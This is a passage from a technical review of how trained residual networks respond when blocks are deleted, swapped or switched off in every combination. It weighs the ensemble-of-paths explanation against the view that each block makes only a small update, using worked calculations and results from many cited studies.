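Later work on ImageNet supports a weaker version of the result. Most of these studies used networks with far fewer than 66 blocks, and most either retrained the network or changed how blocks were deleted.

*Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports that resetting one layer of a trained ResNet-50 to its random initial weights raised the error from 34.74% to 38.54% on average. The standard deviation was 5.36 points, so the damage depended heavily on the layer. Resetting a layer can do more harm than deleting a block, because the branch containing the reset layer still adds its output to the running total. In a separate test, the researchers removed a subset of the layers and trained the rest, which gave an error of 41.50%. This suggests that on ImageNet the remaining layers could not fully compensate for the missing ones, even with training.

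*Practical Network Acceleration with Tiny Sets* (2022) reports accuracies after removing blocks from a 34-layer residual network with 16 blocks. After each removal, the researchers fine-tuned the network on 500 images, a tiny fraction of the training set. Top-1 accuracy was 71.12% with one randomly chosen block removed and 63.47% with five removed. Choosing the blocks by how easily the network could recover from losing them raised these figures to 73.02% and 69.35%. Because of the fine-tuning, all four figures overestimate the accuracy after deletion alone. For comparison, He and colleagues' own 34-layer network reached about 75%.

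In *Practical Network Acceleration with Tiny Sets*, an extended version of that work, Wang and Wu (2023) note that dropping some blocks changes the feature maps a great deal, but that the network recovers easily with a little training. They also faded blocks out by gradually scaling the weights inside them down to zero. The test loss rose smoothly, slowly at first and faster towards the end. This suggests that the later blocks tolerate moderate changes in their input, but that deleting a block entirely can change that input well beyond the range they tolerate best.

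*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is less favourable to ResNet. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed random sets of blocks from trained ImageNet classifiers, with ten random draws for each number of blocks. ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks, fell close to zero accuracy after losing a third of them. After losing the same share, ViT-L, with 24 blocks, kept around 75% accuracy, as did RepLKNet, a convolutional network with very large filters and skip connections. They left ResNet out of the comparison because it was "much more fragile than ViT-B". They give no figures for it, but the baseline in the rest of the paper is ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks.

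The remark is about losing several blocks, so it does not contradict the 2016 ImageNet graph. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), which Veit co-wrote, reports that removing any single block except the first from a trained vision transformer does not substantially lower its accuracy. Removing only a block's attention layers or only its other layers did less harm than removing the whole block, with the attention layers mattering more. Skip connections seem to let networks of quite different designs lose a single block without much harm, but the number of blocks a network can lose varies much more.

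### Many blocks at once

On CIFAR-10, Veit and colleagues deleted between 1 and 20 random blocks from the 54-block network. The error rose smoothly with the number of deletions, reaching about 0.2 after ten. They describe the drop in performance after twenty deletions as severe.

Deleting ten blocks raises the error from 6.10% to 20%, more than three times as high, though "Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks" calls the increase slight. This increase is consistent with the flat graph for single deletions. If each deletion raised the error by the same proportion, a rise from 6.1% to 20% over ten blocks would take about 13% per block. The first deletion would then raise the error from 6.1% to 6.9%, which is nearly invisible on an axis from 0 to 1. Each block may make a small contribution that becomes noticeable only when several are missing.

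*BlockDrop* (2017) reports accuracy when more blocks are removed. Its method saves computation by skipping different blocks for different images, but the paper also tests fixed rules on trained networks, without fine-tuning, for comparison. One rule keeps a random set of blocks, another keeps the first blocks of the network, and a third keeps the early blocks of each stage. ResNet-32 has 15 blocks and ResNet-110 has 54. The last four columns give accuracy in percent.

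| Network and dataset | Blocks kept | Intact | Random blocks | First blocks | Early blocks of each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 10 of 15 | 92.3 | 20.5 | 16.6 | 23.4 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 21 of 54 | 93.2 | 14.5 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 13 of 15 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 50 of 54 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 49.6 |

With 33 of its 54 blocks deleted, the CIFAR-10 network was barely better than guessing. The CIFAR-100 rows show how much depth matters. Deleting four random blocks out of 54 lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, but deleting two out of 15 lowered it by 31. A residual network with about as many blocks as the 2016 VGG had layers is therefore much easier to damage than the residual network Veit et al. compared with VGG. The 15-block network still stayed far above the 1% accuracy that guessing gives on CIFAR-100.

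The drop in accuracy also depends on which blocks are deleted. Deleting four blocks from the ends of the stages in the deeper network lowered accuracy by 22.6 points, nearly four times as much as deleting four at random. Blocks late in a stage may perform computations that the next stage depends on, though a single comparison is weak evidence for that.

*BlockDrop* attributed the rising error in the 2016 experiment to deleting the same blocks for every image. It described a small second network trained to choose which blocks to run for each image, with a reward for correct predictions that used few blocks. On CIFAR-10, the 110-layer network then had an accuracy of 75.4% with an average of 20.1 blocks, against 14.5% with 21 random ones. So small subsets of blocks can classify many images correctly if the right subset is chosen. But the second network also receives the image as input, so its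 choice of blocks could carry information about the class, and this may account for part of the 75.4% accuracy.

### Counting the surviving paths

Veit and colleagues explained the deletion results by counting paths. Deleting a block from a residual network removes the half of the paths that pass through the block's residual branch. A VGG network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

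Deleting ten blocks halves the number of paths ten times, leaving 2⁴⁴ of the original 2⁵⁴, or one in 1,024. The paper gives the remaining share as roughly 10⁻⁶, but this is a mistake, because it takes twenty deletions to reduce the paths to about a millionth.

Long paths suffer most, because they have more branches to lose. A path that enters x of the n branches survives the deletion of d blocks only if all x of its branches are among the n − d that remain. The surviving share of paths of length x is therefore

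C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

For n = 54, d = 10 and x = 5, this is

(44 · 43 · 42 · 41 · 40) / (54 · 53 · 52 · 51 · 50) ≈ 0.34

The same calculation for other lengths gives the following shares of surviving paths.

| Path length | 1 block deleted | 10 deleted | 20 deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% | 8.8% |
| 11 | 80% | 8.0% | 0.30% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.035% | less than 0.000001% |

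The effective paths are those of length 5 to 17, which supplied almost all the gradient in measurements by Veit and his co-authors. They argued that the error rises only slightly with up to ten deletions because many of these paths survive and performance depends mainly on them. About 1.5 trillion survive ten deletions, but that is only about 1.9% of all the effective paths, because far more of them have length 16 or 17 than length 5, and longer paths are more likely to include a deleted block.

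Path counts are consistent with the overall trend, in which errors rise as deletions leave fewer paths, but they explain little else. Each block lies on half of the paths, so by path count alone, deleting a downsampling block should do the same damage as deleting its neighbour. Yet the two clearest peaks in the data occur at downsampling blocks. Path counts also cannot explain why deleting four blocks from the ends of stages does more damage than deleting four random ones.

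The number of paths is also a poor guide to accuracy across networks. An intact ResNet-32 has 2¹⁵ paths, or 32,768, and classifies 92.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The 110-layer network with 21 random blocks left has 2²¹ paths, about two million, but classifies only 14.5% correctly. *BlockDrop* trained the larger network further with only 17 random blocks active, which leaves 131,072 paths, and accuracy recovered to 90.1% because the remaining blocks fitted together better.

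The shape of the error curve fits a network of 54 somewhat redundant blocks as well as it fits an ensemble of 2⁵⁴ paths. Veit and his co-authors also cited the curve as evidence for the ensemble view, because an ensemble's performance changes smoothly with the number of its members, and the residual network's error changed smoothly with the number of valid paths. But the number of paths is 2 to the power of the number of blocks, so any quantity that changes smoothly with one also changes smoothly with the other.

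The error rises too steeply with deletions for a conventional ensemble of 18 quadrillion models. Averaging over a random 18 trillion of them would give almost the same result, yet the network's error more than tripled when deletions left 18 trillion paths. The comparison is imperfect because deletions remove long paths disproportionately, not at random. Still, it seems more natural to describe the network as having lost ten of its 54 parts.

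A smooth rise in average error does not by itself show that individual networks degrade gradually, because averaging over random deletions can also produce a smooth curve. If the random deletions could include the two downsampling blocks, the chance of deleting at least one of them was 4% with one deletion, 34% with ten and 61% with twenty. The average error would therefore rise smoothly even if a network failed badly whenever it lost one of those blocks and hardly at all otherwise. The single-block results rule out a case this extreme.

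### Networks trained with missing blocks

Veit and colleagues repeated the single-block deletions on a network trained with stochastic depth, a method that switches off a random subset of blocks for each batch of images. If the blocks of an ordinary residual network depend on one another, this training should make the network more resilient. It was only slightly more resilient than the ordinary network, and the improvement seemed confined to the downsampling blocks. They concluded that ordinary residual networks do not depend on individual blocks even without this training.

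A reviewer of Veit and colleagues' paper disagreed with its interpretation of the result. The reviewer thought that stochastic depth improved robustness a good deal by training the network as an ensemble, and that the comparison therefore did not support the claim that ordinary residual networks are already ensembles. The reviewer also found the paper inconsistent, because one passage described stochastic depth as training an ensemble and another denied that it induces one.

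The test could hardly have shown a large difference, because deleting one ordinary block did no noticeable harm to either network. Only the downsampling blocks left room for improvement, and the improvement appeared there. Deleting ten or twenty blocks would have compared the two networks under conditions where the ordinary network fails. The recovery to 90.1% in *BlockDrop* shows how much training with blocks missing can help after a heavy loss, although that network could adapt to the reduced set of blocks it would later use.

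### The echo chamber

The reviewer who had raised the problem of the constant vector pointed out that even if the paths do behave like the members of an ensemble, the ensemble could be useless, an "echo chamber" in which all the members vote the same way. Removing some of them would do no harm, because the rest would give the same answer, but combining them would not bring the benefit that ensembles are built for. The reviewer did not think the experiments excluded this possibility.

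The experiments rule out the extreme case in which every path gives the full network's answer by itself, because the error would then stay flat however many blocks were deleted, and it rose instead. But the error could rise in the same way whether the paths mostly agree and each make a few more mistakes than the full network, or make different mistakes that cancel out when combined. Distinguishing these two cases would require comparing the mistakes that different subnetworks make, and the deletion experiments measured only how often the remaining network was right.

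Any subset of the members of a bagging-style ensemble would also work. A residual network still works with one or a few blocks missing, but it fails when more are removed, as the results with 21 random blocks show.

Püttschneider, Heilig and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Optimal Control Perspective of ResNet Training*, found a similar failure in the same 54-block design on CIFAR-10. They passed the features after each block through the remaining skip connections to the classifier, which is equivalent to deleting every later branch. After standard training, only the final output fitted the data well. They then trained a network with an extra penalty for errors at all these intermediate points. With the other 42 blocks removed, its first 12 reached an accuracy of 78.74%, so residual networks can learn to contain usable smaller networks. The penalty lowered the full network's accuracy by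 less than one percentage point. A 12-block network trained separately reached 85.93%.

The echo-chamber reviewer also had a simpler explanation for why deleting a single block does so little harm: each branch's output is small compared with the sum of all the branches' outputs. The reviewer had checked this on deep residual networks and found it true. The reviewer argued that if "ensemble" were defined broadly enough to cover this case too, the claim that residual networks are ensembles would have almost no content.

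## Reordering blocks, and the explanation from small updates

If each branch adds only a little to the running total, as the reviewer argued, then the order of the branches should also matter little. Veit and colleagues had already run a relevant experiment, although they designed it as another test of the ensemble view.

### Swapping blocks in a trained network

The reordering experiment swapped k random pairs of blocks in the trained 54-block CIFAR-10 network, using only pairs whose inputs and outputs had the same shape. The downsampling blocks stayed in place, and every weight kept its trained value.

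To measure the resulting disorder they used the Kendall tau correlation, which compares two orderings pair by pair. If C pairs of blocks keep their original order and D pairs reverse it, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Four blocks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 form six pairs. Swapping blocks 2 and 3 gives 1, 3, 2, 4, which keeps five pairs in their original order and reverses one, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Swapping blocks 1 and 4 gives 4, 2, 3, 1, which reverses every pair except 2 and 3, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 ≈ −0.67. τ ranges from 1 for the original order to −1 for a complete reversal. Swapping distant blocks lowers τ more than swapping neighbours, because it also changes their order relative to the blocks in between.

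Error rose smoothly as τ fell. Veit and colleagues published this result, too, as a graph without a table. They were surprised that one can rearrange a trained network at all, since this puts high-level transformations before low-level ones.

Greff and colleagues qualified that description by noting that blocks can only trade places within a stage, because their shapes must match. In the 54-block network, 18 blocks of the first stage can move and 17 in each of the other two, so only 425 of the 1,431 pairs of blocks can change their order. Over all 54 blocks, τ is still about 0.41 when every stage is completely reversed, and it averages about 0.70 when blocks are shuffled randomly within stages. The experiment therefore never moved a block from one stage to another, and it mixed high and low levels only to the extent that levels differ within a stage.

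### What the path count leaves out

Reordering blocks changes neither the number of paths nor their lengths, because a path is a choice of branches, and the same choices exist whatever order the branches come in. It changes only the sequence in which some paths go through their branches.

Suppose two neighbouring blocks trade places. A quarter of the paths enter both branches, and these paths now do so in the wrong order. The other three quarters are exactly as they were in training. If m blocks lie between the two, more paths change, because a path that enters just one of the swapped branches may also enter some of the branches in between. The share of paths that survive unchanged is then

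1/4 + 1/2^(m+1)

Swapping two blocks with five blocks in between leaves about 27% of the original paths. Deleting two blocks leaves 25%, so the swap destroys almost as many.

A deletion only removes paths, however, while a swap replaces the lost paths with an equal number of new ones, each running its branches in an order that never occurred in training. Whether the network still works depends on what these new paths contribute, which can't be estimated from the path count. If their outputs were useless, one would expect a large error, because they make up about 73% of all paths after one such swap.

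Veit and colleagues described the smooth curve as similar to what one would expect from an ensemble. But the members of a conventional ensemble have no order, since their average is the same whichever model is added first, so there is no ensemble result to compare the curve with. One reviewer of their paper otherwise found the ensemble hypothesis well supported, but wrote that this experiment gave too little ground for calling residual networks ensembles.

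The reordering experiment also lacked a plain network for comparison. Zhao, Pascual and colleagues made this comparison on a small scale in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021). They trained three versions of a simple convolutional network on handwritten digits, with a baseline accuracy of 99.1%. Swapping adjacent layers reduced the plain version's accuracy to chance. A version with layer normalization, which rescales the features of each example separately, did no better. The third version had a skip connection around every convolutional layer, and swapping its layers hardly reduced its accuracy.

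They wanted to explain a similar result for BERT, a 12-layer language model that also has skip connections. Swapping two adjacent layers of BERT reduced its performance by about 2% on average, on a task where its accuracy had been 80.14%. They also kept some layers in place and shuffled the rest at random, a hundred times for each number of fixed layers. The median accuracy fell to chance level only when three or fewer layers stayed in place.

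So the skip connections make reordering possible. This fits both explanations, because skip connections give a network many paths and also make each layer's output an addition to what was there before.

### Deletion at first order, swapping at second order

The small-update explanation does predict how a swap should compare with a deletion. With blocks of the form x + λF(x), as in the Residual Expansion Theorem, an input z that passes through block 1 and then block 2 becomes

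z + λF₁(z) + λF₂(z) + λ² F₂′(z)F₁(z) + terms in λ³ and above

Deleting block 1 changes the output to z + λF₂(z). This removes λF₁(z) and a smaller term in λ², so the change is of order λ.

If the two blocks trade places, the output becomes

z + λF₂(z) + λF₁(z) + λ² F₁′(z)F₂(z) + …

Both terms in λ are still there, because addition does not depend on order. Subtracting one expansion from the other leaves

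λ² [F₂′(z)F₁(z) − F₁′(z)F₂(z)] + terms in λ³ and above

Reducing λ tenfold therefore reduces the effect of a deletion about tenfold and the effect of a swap about a hundredfold.

An example with single numbers shows the difference. Suppose z is 2, F₁ always returns 1, and F₂ returns its input.

| λ | Original order | Block 1 deleted | Block 2 deleted | Blocks swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
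| 0.1 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2.30 |

At λ = 1, the swap changes the output by 1 and the deletions change it by 2 and 3, so the three changes are similar in size. At λ = 0.1, the swap changes it by 0.01, while the deletions change it by 0.11 and 0.21.

In a longer stage, swapping two blocks with m blocks between them reverses the order of 2m + 1 pairs: the two swapped blocks with each other, and each of them with every block in between. At second order, each reversed pair adds one term of the form F_j′F_i − F_i′F_j to the change in output, so the number of terms equals D in the formula for τ. If the terms are of similar size, the output should drift further from the original as τ falls, and the error should rise smoothly.

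Counting reversed pairs also suggests that a swap may not always be milder than a deletion. Two random blocks in a stage of 17 are six places apart on average, so swapping them reverses about 11 pairs. The resulting 11 terms in λ² can add up to more than the single term in λ from a deletion, unless the branches are small enough or the terms partly cancel.

Zhao and colleagues tested all 66 possible swaps of two layers in BERT and found that, as expected, accuracy generally fell as the swapped layers got further apart. The trend reversed beyond a distance of nine, where few pairs remain and where the first and last layers were unusually similar. In other experiments on language models, *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that exchanging two layers never disturbed the output more than replacing one with the other, in any pair tested.

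The second-order terms are small but not zero. In *I Dropped a Neural Net*, Park (2026) solved a puzzle that involved restoring the order of the scattered layers of a trained 48-block residual network. The network is not an image network; it takes 48 numbers and predicts one. Park noted that two blocks approximately commute, with an error proportional to the product of the sizes of their branches, which is the λ² term. That error was enough to recover the original order exactly. Park sorted the blocks by the size of their branches' outputs on the raw data, then swapped neighbouring blocks whenever a swap brought the predictions closer to those of the intact network. After 122 swaps the predictions matched. The network's output depended on the position of every block, even though the blocks were close to interchangeable.

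### Branches that commute because they are aligned

The difference F_j′F_i − F_i′F_j can also be zero when the branches are large. For example, two branches that read and write entirely separate channels can be swapped without changing the network's output.

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, computed the matrix of derivatives of each block's branch and then its top singular vectors, which are the input directions that the matrix stretches most and the output directions it sends them to. In trained residual networks, the top directions of different blocks largely coincided, and within a block the input directions matched the output directions. Matrices that stretch the same perpendicular directions by different amounts give the same product in either order, so swapping two blocks changes little to the extent that their branches behave like these matrices.

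The alignment was absent before training and in networks without skip connections. Its absence without skip connections may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues could swap layers only when skip connections were present. But Li and Papyan did not swap any blocks. They also trained with strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which they say strengthens the alignment, and their convolutional networks reached only 87% to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A standard 110-layer network gets above 93%, and its blocks may be less well aligned.

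Harmless swaps are therefore not proof of small updates. Deletions are a better test of size, because alignment does not remove the first-order term.

### How large the updates are

Kaiming He and colleagues made the earliest measurement in the 2015 paper that introduced residual networks. On CIFAR-10, they recorded the standard deviation of every 3×3 layer's output, after batch normalization and before the ReLU or the addition. The values were generally smaller in residual networks than in plain networks of the same depth, and smaller in the 56-layer and 110-layer residual networks than in the 20-layer one. This supported their motivation for the design, that the best branch functions lie close to zero. But they did not compare the outputs with the running total to which the network adds them, and the effect of deleting a block depends on the ratio between the two.

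*Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (Chang, Meng and colleagues, 2017) treats a residual network as an approximate solution of a differential equation, with each block as one step in time. Removing a block changes the features at that point by exactly the output of that block's residual branch. If that output is tiny, later blocks receive almost the same input as in training.

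They trained ResNet-110, which has 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and measured the lengths of the feature vectors entering and leaving each branch. The outputs were tiny compared with the inputs, except in the first block of each stage. They used this to explain why deleting most blocks does no noticeable harm, and expected shuffling blocks to have a moderate effect, especially in later stages.

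If the differential equation covers a fixed span of time regardless of the network's depth, doubling the number of blocks should halve the size of each step. Chang and colleagues found that the average size of the branch outputs did fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of blocks.

The large first branches match most of the deletion results. In the second and third stages, the first block is the downsampling block, and deleting either of these two blocks visibly raised the error. The first stage fits less well. Chang and colleagues found a large first branch there too, but Veit and colleagues saw no noticeable effect from deleting any ordinary block. The two groups trained separate networks, and a small effect could be hard to see in the 2016 graph.

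Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, measured both quantities for every block in the same networks: the ratio of the branch output's length to its input's length, and the accuracy on CIFAR-10 after deleting that block. They used ResNet-110, a wide network with 12 blocks, and two networks of their own design. One had ten blocks, all at the same resolution, and the other had three groups of ten blocks with average pooling, which shrinks the feature maps without learned weights.

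In the two new designs, the first few branches changed the features a great deal, with the first branch's output up to twice as long as its input. Deleting these early blocks, especially the first, caused a catastrophic loss of accuracy. The later blocks had much smaller ratios, and deleting most of them had minimal effect. In ResNet-110 and the wide network, the ratios and the losses of accuracy were less extreme. Jastrzębski and colleagues suggested that the learned projections between stages make some of the large changes to the features in these networks, and that without the projections the first residual blocks have to make those changes.

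This is strong evidence that a skip connection and many paths are not enough to make a block safe to delete, since the 30-block design has about a billion paths.

Large changes are not always confined to the early blocks. *On Residual Networks Learning a Perturbation from Identity* (2019) reports how far each block moves the features, for networks of many depths on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the first two stages, the early blocks moved the features furthest. In the third stage, blocks at the beginning and end made larger changes than those in the middle. These are absolute distances, so a late block with a large input could still make a small relative change.

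### Why batch normalization makes the branches small

In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) showed that part of the effect exists before training begins. They analysed a simplified block in which the skip connection carries its input unchanged and the branch applies batch normalization, then a ReLU, then one layer of random weights.

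Let V_ℓ be the variance of each feature entering block ℓ, and let V₁ = 1. Each layer has N inputs, and its weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/N, a standard choice for ReLU networks. Because the weights average to zero, the branch output also has mean zero and is uncorrelated with the features on the skip connection. The variance of the sum is then the sum of the variances:

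V_(ℓ+1) = V_ℓ + Var(f_ℓ)

To find the variance of the branch output, call the input to its ReLU u. Each output value is a sum of N terms, and the variance of each weight is 2/N, so

Var(f_ℓ) = N · (2/N) · E[ReLU(u)²] = 2 · E[ReLU(u)²]

The input u is distributed symmetrically around zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which halves the mean square, so E[ReLU(u)²] = Var(u)/2 and therefore Var(f_ℓ) = Var(u).

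Without batch normalization, u is the block's input, and its variance is V_ℓ. The branch then adds as much variance as the skip connection carries, so the variance doubles at every block, and the branch always contributes half of the output variance.

Batch normalization sets the variance of u to about 1, however large the block's input has become. Each branch then adds a variance of 1, so the total grows by 1 per block, which gives V_ℓ = ℓ. The output of block ℓ has variance ℓ + 1, and the share that comes from its branch is

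1 / (ℓ + 1)

The share falls with depth because the running total keeps growing while the branches stay the same size.

| Block ℓ | Branch's share of output variance | Typical size of branch output relative to input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 18 | 5.3% | 0.24 |
| 54 | 1.8% | 0.14 |

The last column, 1/√ℓ, is the square root of a ratio of variances, so it falls much more slowly than the share of variance. At block 54 the branch supplies less than 2% of the variance, but its output is about a seventh as large as its input. It is reasonable to call such an update small, but it is not negligible.

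De and Smith checked the derivation on three untrained networks. Two were fully connected and linear, one with normalization and one without, and both followed the formulas closely. The third was a convolutional residual network with ReLUs, run on CIFAR-10 images. Its variance also grew in proportion to depth, at slightly less than 1 per block. They thought the rate was probably below 1 because convolutional layers add zeros around the edges of an image.

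The derivation assumes identity skip connections, so it excludes downsampling blocks, where a learned projection can change the scale of the running total. If the projection brings the total back to about the size of a single branch output, the count of branches starts again in each stage, which would fit the large first blocks that Chang and colleagues measured. The last branch in an 18-block stage would then supply about 5% of the variance instead of 1.8%.

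Training must also help make the branch outputs small. At initialization, every branch has an output variance of about 1, whether the network has ten blocks or a hundred. Chang and colleagues found that in trained networks, the outputs themselves shrink as the number of blocks grows. De and Smith's argument explains why branch outputs start out small relative to the branch inputs, but not why training keeps them small or shrinks them further.

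### Small steps towards the same features

A small change can still push features into a range where later blocks fail, so the size of the change does not fully explain why later blocks still work after a deletion or a swap. Greff and colleagues proposed that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and the following blocks refine that estimate without changing what the features represent. They called this unrolled iterative estimation. A block in the middle of the stage can then refine a slightly worse estimate, and its position matters less because all the blocks work on the same representation.

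They illustrate the idea with an image from earlier work by Chu and colleagues, which tracks a single channel through the three blocks of the first stage of ResNet-50. Of the nine image patches that activated the channel most after the first block, three showed light sources and six showed reflections on shiny surfaces. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the channel kept its meaning and became more selective.

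Greff and colleagues turned this into a testable condition. Let A be the value that a feature is approaching within a stage, and a_k the feature's value after block k. If every block gives an unbiased estimate, then averaged over images

E[a_k − A] = 0

Subtracting this equation for block k − 1 from the one for block k gives E[a_k − a_(k−1)] = 0. Since a_k − a_(k−1) is what block k's branch adds, every branch should add zero on average. This would also answer the reviewer who wondered why blocks do not add a constant vector to the features.

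Greff and colleagues tested the condition in ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. In the first three stages, the average error was close to zero and its standard deviation fell from block to block. The three blocks of the fourth stage did not fit this pattern. They underestimated the feature values, which means that later branches in the stage added a positive amount on average. Greff and colleagues called this a probable weak link in the architecture. It could equally mean that refinement does not describe this stage well.

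The falling standard deviation is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody can observe A, so the natural substitute is the output of the stage's last block. The error after block k is then the sum of what the remaining branches will add. That sum usually shrinks as fewer branches remain, even if the branches add unrelated random numbers. The average error is more informative, because it would not stay near zero if the branches kept changing features in the same direction.

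Jastrzębski and colleagues asked whether the steps improve the prediction. If a branch's output F(h) is small, the loss after adding it to the features h is approximately

E(h + F(h)) ≈ E(h) + F(h) · ∂E/∂h

The loss falls when F(h) points against the gradient. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors was negative for every block tested, and most negative in the later ones. Each block therefore acts somewhat like a step of gradient descent on the features instead of the weights.

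They also looked at borderline images in ResNet-110, where a change of less than 10% in probability would make a wrong prediction right or a right one wrong. Among the last five blocks, a single block often corrected a considerable share of these images, while accuracy over the whole dataset barely changed. Removing one late block should therefore mostly affect images already close to the decision boundary.

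### A rival to the ensemble view, or another way of stating it

In *On residual network depth*, Dherin and Munn (2025), who proved the Residual Expansion Theorem, treat it as the exact form of the ensemble. On this reading, small updates explain why the network behaves like an ensemble.

This is a legitimate use of the word, but it is a much weaker claim than the one in the 2016 paper. The sum has n main terms instead of 2ⁿ, and every branch could still shift the class scores in the same direction.

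The small-update account explains single deletions better than the path count does. It predicts that the harm depends on the size of the deleted block's branch, as Jastrzębski and colleagues found, whereas the path count predicts no difference between blocks. For swaps, the small-update account predicts that the effect grows with the number of reversed pairs, while the path count gives no definite prediction.

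However, the large early blocks in Jastrzębski and colleagues' networks may also be the ones that compute new features on which everything later depends, so deleting them may do damage because of what they compute rather than because of their size. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of paths fixed and vary the size of the branches. De and Smith's analysis suggests doing this by removing normalization and dividing every block's output by √2 to stop the variance from growing. Each branch then supplies half of its block's output at the start of training. They managed to train such networks with up to 100 layers. If the branches stay large during training, deleting single blocks should do serious damage according to the small-update account, while the path count would predict the same resilience as before.

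One could test whether the ensemble view explains anything beyond the small-update account by deleting different sets of blocks and comparing the average of the reduced networks' predictions with those of the best single reduced network. If averaging helps about as much as it does for separately trained networks, the reduced networks differ in a useful way. Otherwise, the small-update account is enough.

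That account also has limits, because many small updates can interact strongly. If 54 blocks each add 1/54 of their input, the output is (1 + 1/54)⁵⁴ ≈ 2.69 times the input, and deleting one block lowers it by less than 2%. The input and the 54 terms that each involve one block account for only 2 of the 2.69. The rest, about a quarter of the output, comes from combinations of two or more blocks. Deleting 20 blocks lowers the output by 31%, and a classifier fitted to the intact output may no longer work well.

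Networks with fewer blocks may not have small updates. Yan and colleagues multiplied every branch of a trained ImageNet network with eight blocks by 0.8, without retraining, and about 27% of its predictions changed. They also directly measured the joint effects of groups of branches. In networks with eight and 16 blocks, the contributions that require many branches together outweighed those of single branches and pairs.

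## Switching blocks off in every combination

Yan and colleagues could measure these joint effects directly because their networks had few enough blocks to test every combination. They used two standard residual networks trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 with eight blocks and ResNet-34 with 16, and ran each image through them with every possible set of branches switched off. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ such sets, so each image took 256 runs of ResNet-18 or 65,536 runs of ResNet-34. The main measurements used 10,000 images for ResNet-18 and 1,000 for ResNet-34, about 68 million runs in all.

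They switched branches off in the same way as in the 2016 deletions, without retraining, and recorded the network's 1,000 class scores for each pattern. The main text describes the images as validation images, while the appendix describes them as unlabelled test images. This discrepancy does not affect the measurements, because they compare the reduced networks with the full network rather than with the correct answers.

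### Adding and averaging the subnetworks

If each subnetwork contributed separately to the prediction, adding or averaging their outputs should reproduce the full network's scores. Yan and colleagues tried a plain sum, a plain average and a centred sum, which subtracts the all-off network's output from the others so that it counts only once. The table compares the results with the full network's scores. Error is the distance from the full scores that remains after the best possible rescaling, as a fraction of the full scores' length, so a list of zeros would have an error of 1.

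| Network | Method | Length relative to full scores | Error after rescaling | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Sum | 79.4 | 0.96 | 0.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Average | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Centred sum | 77.4 | 0.96 | 0.6% |
| ResNet-34 | Sum | 18,852 | 0.89 | 2.5% |
| ResNet-34 | Average | 0.29 | 0.89 | 2.5% |
| ResNet-34 | Centred sum | 17,750 | 0.88 | 2.4% |

One reason for the failure is that the average mostly combines subnetworks too damaged to classify well. A subnetwork has half of its branches off on average, and only nine of ResNet-18's 256 patterns and 17 of ResNet-34's 65,536 have at most one branch off.

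The other reason is that a subnetwork with k branches on contains 2ᵏ paths, so adding up subnetworks counts many paths repeatedly. This makes the test fail even for linear branches, where the output is a sum over paths. Suppose each of two blocks doubles its input by adding a copy of it. For an input of 1, the four subnetworks output 1, 2, 2 and 4. Their sum is 9 and their average is 2.25, but the full network outputs 4. In a linear network, averaging over all subnetworks is equivalent to halving every branch, which here gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

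The test therefore refutes the idea that the output is a plain sum or average over all subnetworks, but not the path expansion. Yan and colleagues say that their results do not challenge the path view as a description of the network's structure. Veit and colleagues had not claimed that the output was such an average, and wrote that residual networks are "not strict ensembles". The test also does not show whether an average over subnetworks with only one or two missing blocks would match the full network.

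### The Möbius decomposition

To get contributions that do add up, Yan and colleagues used Möbius inversion, which subtracts from each subnetwork's output everything that smaller subnetworks already account for. Suppose a network has two blocks, and its score for "cat" depends on which branches are on:

| Branches on | Score | Term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Block 1 | 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Block 2 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
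| Both | 7 | 7 − (1 + 2 + 1) = 3 |

Block 1 adds 2 by itself and block 2 adds 1. Together they add another 3, which neither produces alone. The four terms sum to 7, the full network's score.

For any set S of branches, let v(S) be the score with exactly those branches on. The term for S is

Δ_S = Σ_(T⊆S) (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

where T runs over all subsets of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of branches in S. This number is the term's interaction order. For three branches the formula gives

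Δ₁₂₃ = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(none)

The terms for all subsets of a set U always add up to exactly v(U). This holds for any function of on-off switches, so the almost perfect reconstruction that Yan and colleagues report confirms their arithmetic but is not evidence about residual networks. The method is an anchored decomposition, a type that *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces back at least to work by Sobol' in 1969.

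The terms are closely related to paths. If the branches are linear, the term for a set of branches is exactly what the path through those branches computes. For two nonlinear blocks, the joint term in the network's output features is

f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) − f₂(y₀)

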